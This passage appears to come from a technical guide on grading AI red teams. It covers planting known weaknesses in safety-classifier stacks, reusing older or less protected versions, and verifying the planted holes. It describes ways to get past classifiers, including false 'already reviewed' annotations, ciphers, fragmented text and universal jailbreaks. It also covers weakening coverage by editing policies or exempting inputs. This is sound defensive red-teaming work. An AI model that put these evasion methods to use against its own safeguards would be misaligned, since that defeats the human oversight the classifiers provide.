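OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a later classifier of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes and reasons through the supplied policy before it labels a text. Anyone can download the models, and the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor, according to its model card (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). A tester could therefore run a private copy and change its coverage by editing the policy.

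The edit is this simple only if the policy has an entry to delete. If the company had banned all cheese-making advice in one sentence, the tester would have to add an exception for blue cheese, and classifiers handle exceptions badly. It would be better to rewrite the ban as a list of cheeses, use the full list in the reference stack, and delete blue cheese only from the weakened stack's copy, so that the deleted entry is the only difference between the two stacks.

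Some newer systems store their policy as a collection of past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. It retrieves the past cases most similar to a new post, and each case that is similar enough votes for its own label. To take blue cheese out of coverage in such a system, the tester should relabel the blue-cheese cases as permitted rather than delete them. After a deletion, cheddar cases might decide the vote, or, if no case were similar enough, the system would send the post to a human reviewer.

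### Do classifiers obey the edited policy?

OpenAI gave its gpt-oss-safeguard models several policies at once and counted a text as correctly classified only if the model was right under every policy. The larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy they were given. A classifier might therefore keep enforcing a category after the tester deletes it from the policy, particularly if most policies ban what the category covers.

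*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested obedience in more detail. It paired 1,000 conversations with written policies, and each model had to name every rule that a conversation had broken. The simplest policies had about 16 rules, which a model could judge separately. With these, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model named exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and rules that apply only under certain conditions, its score fell to 2.0%. The score of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

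Exact match is a strict standard, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules and one mistake made the whole answer count as wrong. A more lenient measure is the share of errors among all the rules that the model named or should have named. For gpt-oss-safeguard, that share rose from 18% to 52%. With most models, exceptions became the largest source of error, often because the model applied one after seeing a single phrase that resembled its condition. For example, a ban on cheese-making "except blue cheese" might let through a cheddar recipe because the user mentioned Stilton in passing.

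When Zhang and colleagues had the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already assembled, its exact matches on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A tester could apply this method by running a separate check for each kind of cheese, in both the target and the reference stack, and then switching off the check for blue cheese. The other checks would receive the same text as before, so the deletion could not affect them. This method requires several classifier calls for every message.

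An image benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the tester's problem because it tests classifiers on the same picture under policies that permit it and policies that block it. A classifier earns credit on the paired score only if it handles the change correctly. Out of 100, Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5. The researchers' own model scored 72.1 after training on matched pairs, in which one policy allowed an image and another blocked it. It scored 70.4 on policies that were not in its training.

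Llama Guard's low score is surprising because the first version in the family learned to ignore categories deleted from its policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) suggests the score is low because Meta trained and evaluated the first and third versions on a single set of categories each. That is slightly unfair to Inan and colleagues, who also tested the first version on two outside datasets with different categories. A tester should not assume that a classifier follows an edited policy just because its developer advertises the feature.

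The boundary of what was removed from coverage may also shift between runs. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes a test of gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions for robots. The classifier's scores clustered so close to 1 that the cutoff had to be within a hundred-millionth of it, and some verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the run. They ran everything three times and took the majority verdict. A red team that sent the same borderline request twice, such as one about blue-veined brie, might get a recipe once and a refusal once.

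None of these experiments tests whether deleting one category changes how the classifier treats everything else. A tester can check this by sending matched requests, such as the same question about Stilton (the deleted category) and about cheddar, to the original and edited stacks several times. If the edit worked, only the verdicts on Stilton will differ between the two stacks.

### Retraining without the category

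OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer guarding against serious harm may well prefer a trained classifier. Anthropic uses trained classifiers. A trained classifier has no policy to edit at run time, so the tester has to change what it learns.

Sharma and colleagues begin with a plain-language list of restricted and permitted content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the restricted content includes obtaining controlled chemicals, and the permitted content includes school chemistry. A helpful-only model writes requests that span the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then make more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They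 add a pool of ordinary conversations labelled harmless and train both classifiers on the mixture. The input classifier learns to judge the whole request, while the output classifier learns to predict, at every token, whether the full answer will be harmful.

To leave blue cheese out of the classifier's coverage, the tester would remove it from the restricted list and delete every training example derived from it, including translations, paraphrases, and automated attacks that started from a blue-cheese request. If a few French versions of a Roquefort recipe stay in the data, the classifier may still learn to flag blue cheese in French.

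Removing the blue cheese examples probably isn't enough. The classifier still trains on many cheddar and brie recipes labelled harmful, and nothing in that data distinguishes Stilton from them. The tester should add blue cheese to the permitted list and generate harmless examples from it. Sharma and colleagues found that data from their permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, compared with classifiers that trained on the pool of ordinary conversations without it. They think the extra examples helped the classifier learn the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs.

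Sharma and colleagues' permitted list has a section that includes requests for help with ransomware, counterfeit money and other crimes. They labelled these requests harmless because the classifier's only job was to detect chemical weapons, and dropping this section from the list made the classifier worse. So Anthropic has already taught a classifier to ignore specific harmful subjects, though it did this to sharpen the classifier's focus, not to test a red team.

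The choice of starting model also affects the gap in coverage. Sharma and colleagues got the best classifiers from a model that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Models with safety training did worse, probably because that training had already shaped what they classified as harmful. For example, such a model might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution restricts only explosives used in chemical weapons. A safety-trained model could therefore keep blocking the omitted category even after a tester retrains it.

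Retraining on fewer examples might unintentionally make the target slightly worse at catching every cheese, since classifiers in the same study generally became more robust with more training data. To prevent this, the tester can replace the removed examples with others, retrain the reference classifiers by the same recipe, and set the thresholds of both stacks on the same conversations. This takes four training runs if each stack has an input and an output classifier.

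### Exempting a kind of input

An exemption rule checks each message before it reaches the classifier, and any message with a specified property skips the classifier. The company in the example might exempt messages in Danish, spreadsheet attachments, messages of fewer than twenty words, or anything that arrives through a partner's connection. A programmer can add such a rule in a few lines of code and remove it just as quickly, and the classifier would still pass all its own tests.

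The boundary of the excluded category is exact if software can read the property without judgement, as it can with length or access route. Language is harder because a detector may misidentify the language of a short message or one that mixes Danish with English. A length rule must also specify how it applies to conversations. Llama Guard can classify several turns together, so a short request that skips the check on one turn may be checked on the next, unless the rule exempts the whole conversation.

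If the classifier exempts Danish, it lets through Danish messages about any cheese, so the red team has to discover a kind of input rather than a subject. The tester could narrow the exemption to Danish messages about blue cheese, but that requires a way to recognise the subject, and any recognition mistakes would make the exemption's boundary inexact again.

Real systems have similar gaps even when nobody has deliberately weakened them. Because gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text, a company that accepts images needs another way to check them. OpenAI also says that its internal version of the classifier takes too much computing power to run on everything, so smaller classifiers decide what it examines. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Llama Guard 3 by language and for filtering inputs, outputs or both. A tester who plans to exempt one language would need figures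 like these to know how much protection the exemption removes.

### Opening the hole at both ends

Suppose the tester deletes blue cheese from the input classifier's policy but forgets to delete it from the output classifier's. When a user asks for a Stilton recipe, the input classifier lets the request through and the model writes the recipe. The output classifier then blocks the recipe because its policy still lists blue cheese, so the user gets nothing, just as before the change.

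Llama Guard judges requests and answers in separate calls, so the tester has to edit the policy in both. An exemption rule has to mark the whole exchange, or the answer to an exempted request will still go through the usual check. An exchange classifier is simpler to weaken because it handles both the request and the answer. In Anthropic's production cascade, however, retraining only the second classifier might not remove the category from coverage, since the probe contributes more than half of the combined score.

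Even when the input and output classifiers both permit a category, the answer may still be blocked because it resembles a neighbouring one. A Stilton recipe starts much like a cheddar recipe, with warm milk, rennet and a knife for cutting the curd. An output classifier that checks only the answer, as the model writes it, may block the recipe as hard cheese before the text mentions blue mould. An exchange classifier also has the word "Stilton" from the request, so it is less likely to make this mistake. The exemption may therefore have to be broader for the output classifier than for the input classifier, for instance by permitting general advice on curdling milk.

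Classifiers can easily confuse neighbouring subjects. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard academic test, but 26% of those in a harder one. The researchers attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors. A small classifier for a technical subject could likewise still flag many of the inputs deliberately removed from its coverage, by mistaking them for ones it still covers.

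Catch-all categories are another source of leakage. Llama Guard's original policy includes a category called Criminal Planning, which applies only when a request fits no other category. If a tester deletes the category for illegal weapons, the catch-all's wording then covers a request for help buying one. The training examples that Inan and colleagues relabelled as safe have the opposite effect, so the tester would have to run some requests to see which influence is stronger. In the cheese stack, the catch-all for other home dairy projects would probably cover Stilton, so the tester could replace it in both stacks with a short list of specific products, such as yogurt and butter.

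### When the model refuses by itself

Developers don't train models to refuse questions about Stilton, so in the cheese stack the gap in coverage is visible as soon as the classifiers let the request through. With a dangerous subject, the main model may refuse on its own, and the red team never sees that the classifiers would have allowed the answer.

A low success rate doesn't show whether the tester failed to take a category out of coverage or the model is refusing the requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that the input classifier passes 95% of requests in the omitted category and the output classifier passes 90% of the answers that reach it. If the model always answers, about 86% of requests succeed. If the model refuses nine times out of ten, about 9% succeed. If the model always answers but the tester forgot to weaken the output classifier, which passes only 5% of answers, about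 5% succeed. The last two cases are hard to tell apart by success rate alone, but the tester can distinguish them by logging each layer's decision separately.

A red team with a good jailbreak may easily get past the model's refusals. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-team attacks, safety training cut the success rate only from about 16%, for a helpful-only model, to 14%. People had designed these attacks to get around safeguards, so the results don't show how often the model would refuse a plain question.

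Anthropic trains its input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the subject. If a red teamer has to disguise a request to get past the model, the disguise might trigger the classifier even when the request falls in the omitted category. The classifier would then let through only plain requests in that category, which the model refuses. Before blaming a red team for missing the gap, a tester has to prove that some request can get past both the classifier and the model.

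One remedy is to put a helpful-only model behind the weakened classifiers, so the red team's score no longer depends on how well it persuades the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for government testers. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and refine it against harder ones.

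Classifiers built from general-purpose models also sometimes refuse to give a verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 declined to judge 7.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. If a stack blocks cases that have no verdict, these refusals will block, at random, some cases that the planted hole was meant to let through. If it allows them, some cases that the classifier was still meant to catch will get through.

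### Choosing a method

The comparison below is a judgement based on how the methods work, since no published study has tried all three on the same stack.

| Method | Cost | Edges of the hole | Real fault it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a category from the policy | Minutes of editing, plus checks | Blurred by neighbouring categories and unstable verdicts | A subject that the policy's writers forgot |
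| Retrain without the category | New data and several training runs | Gradual, and hard to predict before testing | A subject that was rare or mislabelled in training |
| Exempt a kind of input | A few lines of code | Exact for length or access route, less so for language | A configuration mistake or an unsupported format |

For a first trial, deleting a category from the policy is the sensible choice if the classifier is given its policy as text. Retraining is better when the tester wants the red team to face the uneven boundaries of a real trained classifier. Exempting a kind of input, such as spreadsheets, gives the clearest score because there is no dispute about whether a message was exempt.

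Removing a category from coverage imitates a realistic fault. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares classifiers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful content a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On content governed by Instagram's rules, which ban both hate speech and identity misrepresentation, the classifiers averaged 0.715 for the first and only 0.273 for the second. A red team that checks only the obvious categories would miss such weaknesses in real products.

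However, a subject missing from coverage mostly tests whether the red team is thorough, since a plain question about blue cheese gets an answer. A red teamer who starts with elaborate disguises could even do worse than a beginner, because the classifiers may block the disguise.

### The weaknesses that government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after the company deployed them. Anthropic's account gives examples of the weaknesses they reported:

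- Hidden instructions or false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material, could make a classifier miss harmful content.
- Ciphers and character substitutions could conceal a request.
- Attackers could hide harmful text by scattering it in fragments.
- One universal jailbreak encoded the whole interaction in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response because a patch for that one attack would have left related attacks open.

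The testers also built automated systems that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. A planted hole could show whether a red team has a comparable way of searching for weaknesses.

All the weaknesses on this list concern the form of a request, and none involves a subject left out of coverage. The list is only a selection, and the testers had little reason to look for missing subjects because Anthropic had given them its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. Even so, a tester who wants to imitate these findings should remove a kind of input from coverage rather than a subject like blue cheese.

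An exemption most closely imitates the false annotations. The tester could make the stack skip its checks whenever a message carries a particular harmless label, then see whether the red team discovers that labels matter. The imitation is imperfect because the rule applies every time the label appears, whereas a classifier that has learned to rely on such labels may do so only in some contexts.

Retraining the classifier without any examples in a particular cipher may not be enough to make it miss that cipher. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the data augmentation, and it still blocked about 95% of them. The researchers suspect that some of those attempts damaged the model's answers enough to make them look suspicious, and so easier for the output classifier to catch. But the result suggests that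 a classifier can detect harmful content in a form it wasn't trained on, so the tester may have to add examples in the chosen cipher and label them harmless. In the cheese stack, a red team that found the right cipher could then get a recipe for any cheese.

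## Can an older or less protected version serve as the target?

A developer may already have a weaker system, which would save the work of deleting categories and retraining classifiers. When a developer replaces its classifiers, it can keep the old ones and records of the attacks that beat them. Developers also build copies of their current systems with some safeguards switched off, mostly for government testers. A tester could give either kind to a red team without adding new weaknesses, but would still need to know how much weaker it is than the current system and which attacks it misses.

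### Four versions of one defence

The most detailed public record of successive versions comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who had people attack four versions of Anthropic's classifiers: the previous-generation pair of input and output classifiers, the exchange classifier, the first two-stage cascade, and the production system with the linear probe. In each campaign, red teamers received eight target questions and looked for a single strategy that would get them all answered. They reported how long each attack took to develop and earned more for each question answered, up to a maximum that ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns.

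Some systems received far more attention than others, so the researchers ranked them by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
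|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Ranking the systems by discovery time gives a different order. The four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours each, and the production system's only vulnerability took 30.

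Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any system in the series. But a system with only one discovery has no faster one to lower its minimum. By average discovery time, the production system looks slightly easier to break than the cascade and much easier than the exchange classifier, whose two discoveries must have averaged between 50 and 65 hours. The researchers prefer the rate per query because they expect the other measures to depend more on how much red teaming each system received.

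### How firm is the ranking?

The counts are too small to establish the order of the four systems. The earlier calculation for the first two rows gave a chance of about one in five, but it treated the last-generation system's rate as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in both counts raises the chance to about one in four (a one-sided p-value of 0.25), and researchers usually want 0.05 or less.

The cascade and the production system are even harder to tell apart. If they were equally robust, the production system would do at least this well by chance about half the time. By a rough calculation, a tester would need about 1.7 million queries on each of two systems to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one between the first two rows.

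Grouping the three newer systems gives a firmer result. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, and chance would produce a gap that large just under 5% of the time. But the grouping was chosen after the results were known, and all these calculations treat queries as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Anthropic also changed the rules partway through, before the cascade campaign. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with the grading criteria, as practice material. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of an undefended model's detail. The same changes applied to the production system.

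The practice material and larger rewards probably helped the attackers, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced. The fairest comparisons are therefore between systems tested under the same rules, which are the first two and the last two. Neither difference is close to statistical significance.

The model behind the classifiers also changed within both pairs. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little for the first pair, because in earlier tests classifiers stopped far more attacks than the model's own safety training did. The argument is reasonable for refusals, but a more capable model may also follow an elaborate code more accurately, which would help an attacker.

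Refusal rates alone can differ widely between an older model and a newer one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its flagship model, Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A tester who used the whole GPT-5.6 product as an easier version of Astra would change both the model's refusals and the classifiers at once.

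To avoid this, the tester could put the old classifiers around the current model. This should work for classifiers that read text, but not for a linear probe, which reads the activations of one particular model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic's method of counting queries could also distort a comparison with a weakened target. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude anyone using the programme's access for something else. A weaker classifier refuses less, so more genuine red teamers would miss the 5% cutoff and their queries would not be counted. If the tester still counted the vulnerabilities they found, the rate of vulnerabilities per query would look too high. A tester comparing several versions should decide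 in advance whose queries to count.

The results make the last-generation system a reasonable choice for an easier target, but they don't establish four reliable levels of difficulty. Even on the easiest system, red teamers found only about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries, so a competent team could easily finish a short vendor trial against it with nothing to report. A tester who wants graded targets would do better to replay a fixed set of attacks against every version of the safeguards on the same model, and then have several red teams of known ability attack each version under the same rules.

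Evidence from other developers also suggests that older versions are generally easier to jailbreak. According to Computer Weekly, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across model generations. It also found that protection varied widely between systems, so a version's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to jailbreak.

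### The 2025 prototype and public demonstration

Anthropic had run two earlier trials that show how much the conditions of a test affect its difficulty. The first used the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions.

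No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, arguing that an attack that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. His objection is even stronger when the aim is to test red teams, because a pass-or-fail rule would have given all 183 participants the same score. Counting the questions each participant got the model to answer would have separated them.

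The second trial was a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, in which anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 339 people passed the first level and four passed the last, with those four finishing on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline, because that person fed the model parts of an answer and adapted the attack to some of the questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000.

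The two trials involved similar amounts of work (Anthropic put the demonstration at about 3,700 hours), but only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. The prototype was far stricter, which may explain most of the difference. The questions and participants also differed, and the demonstration had an automated grader that gave quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that this feedback made the attackers' work easier than it would be in reality. Because the time a red team needs to break an old version depends partly on the help it gets, a tester who reuses that version without the grader cannot assume that the old times still apply.

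The demonstration system would make a better target than the prototype. Participants reached different levels, and at least one universal jailbreak works against the system. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, so everyone attacked the same system. The prototype refused so much harmless material that a red team would struggle to tell what its classifiers were meant to block.

### What government testers received

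Governments have had access to a wider range of versions than bounty participants. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI access to models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed, descriptions of the architecture, and a record of known vulnerabilities. Helpful-only models let them score harmful answers more precisely.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores. An attacker can use a score to check whether a change of wording brought the request closer to getting through, whereas a refusal shows only that the attempt failed.

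OpenAI made similar arrangements with AISI for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), from May 2025 the institute received prototype safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected mitigations so that testers could probe individual parts of the system, and built custom configurations based on their findings. It also turned off account bans.

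AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so anyone developing one would probably have been banned under normal conditions.

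OpenAI's selective switching is close to building a weakened target, but neither company describes using these versions to grade red teams. Both wanted to find real weaknesses faster. The same range of versions could also be used to grade a red team, which would attack progressively better-protected copies while an examiner records where it stops succeeding. The examiner would have to withhold the list of known vulnerabilities because it contains the answers. Live scores could also reveal some planted holes, because a whole category of harmful requests would score unusually low.

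### Less protected products on sale

Anthropic now sells the same model at two levels of protection. It introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), they share an underlying architecture and differ mainly in their output controls. Fable has classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those restrictions removed. The September versions follow the same pattern, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

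This pair would show how much the classifiers add, but a missing classifier gives a red team nothing to search for.

When Fable's cybersecurity classifiers detect a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card. A red team could therefore receive a useful answer and report a breach even though the classifier had worked. To avoid this, the team would have to log which model produced each answer.

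A tester can also find a less protected target within a current product by making harmful requests on a different subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A red team could warm up on the easier subjects, but its success there would be a poor measure of how well it attacks the defences that matter most, because companies concentrate their investment on a few kinds of misuse.

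### One attack against three configurations

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card gives a cleaner comparison than Anthropic's four campaigns, because OpenAI ran a single attack against several levels of protection. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then measured how well the best one worked on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take a model hundreds of steps.

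With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the attack, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The disguise therefore barely reduced the model's ability. The attack succeeded 10.0% of the time against the safeguards OpenAI had at the start of its internal campaign, and 0% of the time after OpenAI added further mitigations.

The zero is weak evidence about other attacks, because this attack guided the improvements. But that is useful for testing a red team, since the middle configuration is vulnerable to at least one known attack that the final one blocks. A tester could use the middle configuration as the weakened target and the final one as the reference stack.

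Outside testers also examined GPT-5.6 while its safeguards were changing. Four private red-teaming organisations worked on it for more than a month from 3 June 2026, with access to the classifiers' labels and the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. AISI tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find similar ones.

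A developer that saved a copy after each round would have a series of targets, each with at least one attack known to work. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the later copies were harder to break, since AISI broke all of them. The hours testers needed in each round would be a better measure of difficulty, if the developer allowed for what they had learned from earlier rounds.

### Old versions compared with planted holes

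An old version's main advantage is that its weaknesses are realistic. They arose from ordinary mistakes and limits in training, and some would be hard to invent. For example, government testers found that Anthropic's early classifiers were vulnerable to false review notes, a weakness few testers would have thought to plant.

An older version's best-known weaknesses may also be public. Cunningham and colleagues illustrated both kinds of attack that beat the last-generation system, and Anthropic's announcement lists the strategies that worked best in its demonstration. A team that succeeds with one of these has shown that it can find and adapt a published attack, but not that it can discover a new one. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity makes the same distinction, giving techniques that are already public the highest score for discoverability. Public methods may also find weaknesses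 that nobody has described. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Publicly known flaws can still be useful for screening red teams. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 comparison of live models, sets a minimum standard that no known or easily found example of certain jailbreaks should reliably get dangerous help. Safeguards that fail this standard lack state-of-the-art security, but those that pass aren't necessarily secure. A red team that cannot break an old version with published attacks would be a poor choice to check whether a new product meets that standard.

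A more serious problem is that nobody has a complete list of an old version's vulnerabilities. The 13 in Anthropic's last-generation system are only the ones its red teamers found, and experts outside the bounty later broke the cascade in ways that bounty participants had not. If a new team finds three of the 13 and two others, the tester can credit all five but can't calculate what share of the total the team missed. A tester who plants a vulnerability knows exactly where at least one is.

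An old version may also reflect an old policy. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless and low-risk requests. If an older model helps with one of these requests, the developer may have chosen to allow it. The tester should judge each answer by the policy that applied to the old version, or remove such requests from the trial.

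A compromise is to undo one recorded fix in the current stack. This would restore a real weakness at a known location and leave the rest up to date. No published trial appears to have tested a red team this way, but the necessary records exist. For example, OpenAI responded to AISI's 2025 reports with engineering changes, corrections to the way it enforced its policy, and extra training for its classifiers.

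Engineering changes are probably the easiest to undo, because programmers normally keep a history of their code. A team can undo extra training by returning to an earlier classifier, which may differ in other ways, or by retraining the current one without the relevant examples. Some fixes, such as Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards after a universal jailbreak, are too large to reverse on their own.

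Before using any of these versions, the tester also has to confirm that the intended one is running. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked.

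## How do you check that a planted hole is real and can be found?

After the tester deletes blue cheese from a classifier's policy, another layer or the main model may still block a request for a Stilton recipe. The edit may also let through recipes for other cheeses, or the gap may be too obscure for any reasonable search to find. If the tester doesn't notice these problems, the red team will be marked down for the tester's mistake.

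Four checks, in this order, guard against that:

1. The hole exists if the reference stack blocks a request that the weakened target lets through.
2. It is reachable if the model then gives a useful answer.
3. It is contained if the target still blocks neighbouring requests.
4. It can be found if someone outside the red team finds it without the answer key, which is the tester's record of what was planted and where.

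No published procedure appears to combine all four for safety classifiers, but software testers and jailbreak researchers already use versions of most of them.

### Planted bugs that change nothing

Software testers call a program with a deliberately planted bug a mutant. They run their existing tests on it, and if every test still passes, the tests probably have a gap. But the tests will also pass if the mutant is equivalent, meaning that its code differs from the original but behaves the same on every input. Suppose a shop sells only whole cheeses, and its program gives a discount on more than nine. A mutant that gives the discount on ten or more always charges the same price, so no test can tell the two programs apart. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are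 equivalent.

A planted bug can also leave no trace because the tests never reach it, or because it runs without causing a visible failure. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted 122 bugs, one at a time, in OpenStack, software for running cloud services, and ran the same series of operations after planting each one. Six bugs were dormant, meaning that the operations never reached the altered code. In another 51 runs, the altered code ran but nothing visibly went wrong. Only 65 bugs, just over half, caused an observable failure.

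They could not tell why the 51 bugs had no visible effect. OpenStack might have caught the error, the bug might matter only when the system is used differently, or the changed code might behave the same as the original. Location made a large difference. In the storage service, which often stops errors from spreading, 35 of 56 bugs ran without visible effect, compared with 16 of 66 in the computing service. The same edit to a classifier could likewise open a hole in one safeguard stack and do nothing in another with more overlapping layers.

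De Rosa and colleagues conclude that anyone planting a bug should confirm at least four properties. The altered program must be valid and deployable. The change must stay within its intended scope and leave the program's interface alone. The test's operations must activate the change, and activating it must have an observable effect. In the cheese stack, this means that the edited policy loads and runs, that it changes only the treatment of blue cheese, that requests reach the edited part, and that a user gets a recipe the reference stack would have blocked. A red-team trial also needs to check whether a person searching for the hole could find it, which these four properties don't cover.

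### Sending the same requests to both stacks

The tester checks that the hole exists by sending the same blue-cheese requests to the weakened target and the reference stack. In the table below, a request passes if neither the request nor its answer triggers a block.

| Weakened target | Reference stack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Blocks | The planted hole |
| Blocks | Blocks | No hole for this request, or another layer still covers it |
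| Passes | Passes | A permitted request, or an unplanted hole |
| Blocks | Passes | A side effect of the edit, or random variation |

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, made the same kind of comparison in software. They planted bugs in changes to three open-source Python projects, had a language model write tests, and ran each test on the faulty and the correct version. In two of the projects, about two-thirds of the tests passed on both versions, so they didn't detect the bug. Many blue-cheese requests will probably be just as uninformative, so a tester should prepare far more of them than the comparison seems to need.

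The tester should also log whether each request reached the edited component. If the tester has retrained only the second classifier in a cascade, the edit has no effect on requests that the first classifier doesn't escalate. If such a request passes, it also passes the reference stack.

Logs alone are not enough, because a system can report success when something has gone wrong. In one of the OpenStack runs, the software confirmed that it had attached a storage volume, but the volume was unusable, which the researchers discovered only by trying to write data to it and read it back. The equivalent precaution for a safeguard stack is to save exactly what the user received. The software error that kept releasing text after Anthropic's output classifier had flagged an answer could easily have looked like a successful block in the classifier's own log.

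### Repeating each request

The main model's answers can vary between runs, as a classifier's verdicts can, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that repeated sampling could expose unsafe answers after an initial refusal. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

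Suppose a request gets through the weakened target 30% of the time. A single run would miss the hole 70% of the time, but ten runs would reveal it 97% of the time. If the same request gets through the reference stack 5% of the time, ten runs on that stack would produce at least one success 40% of the time. A tester who records only whether a request ever succeeded could conclude that both stacks have the hole. It is better to run each request equally often on both stacks and compare the success rates.

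Small differences between the target and the reference stack can still be luck. A request might succeed in three of ten runs on the target and none of ten on the reference stack. If both stacks were equally strict, three successes would all fall on the target about one time in ten. With six successes in twenty runs against none in twenty, that chance drops to about one in a hundred.

The tester can remove some of the variation by saving a set of answers from an undefended model and running both stacks' classifiers on the same text. Any difference then comes from the classifiers. This doesn't replace the live comparison, because the guarded model may write different answers or refuse.

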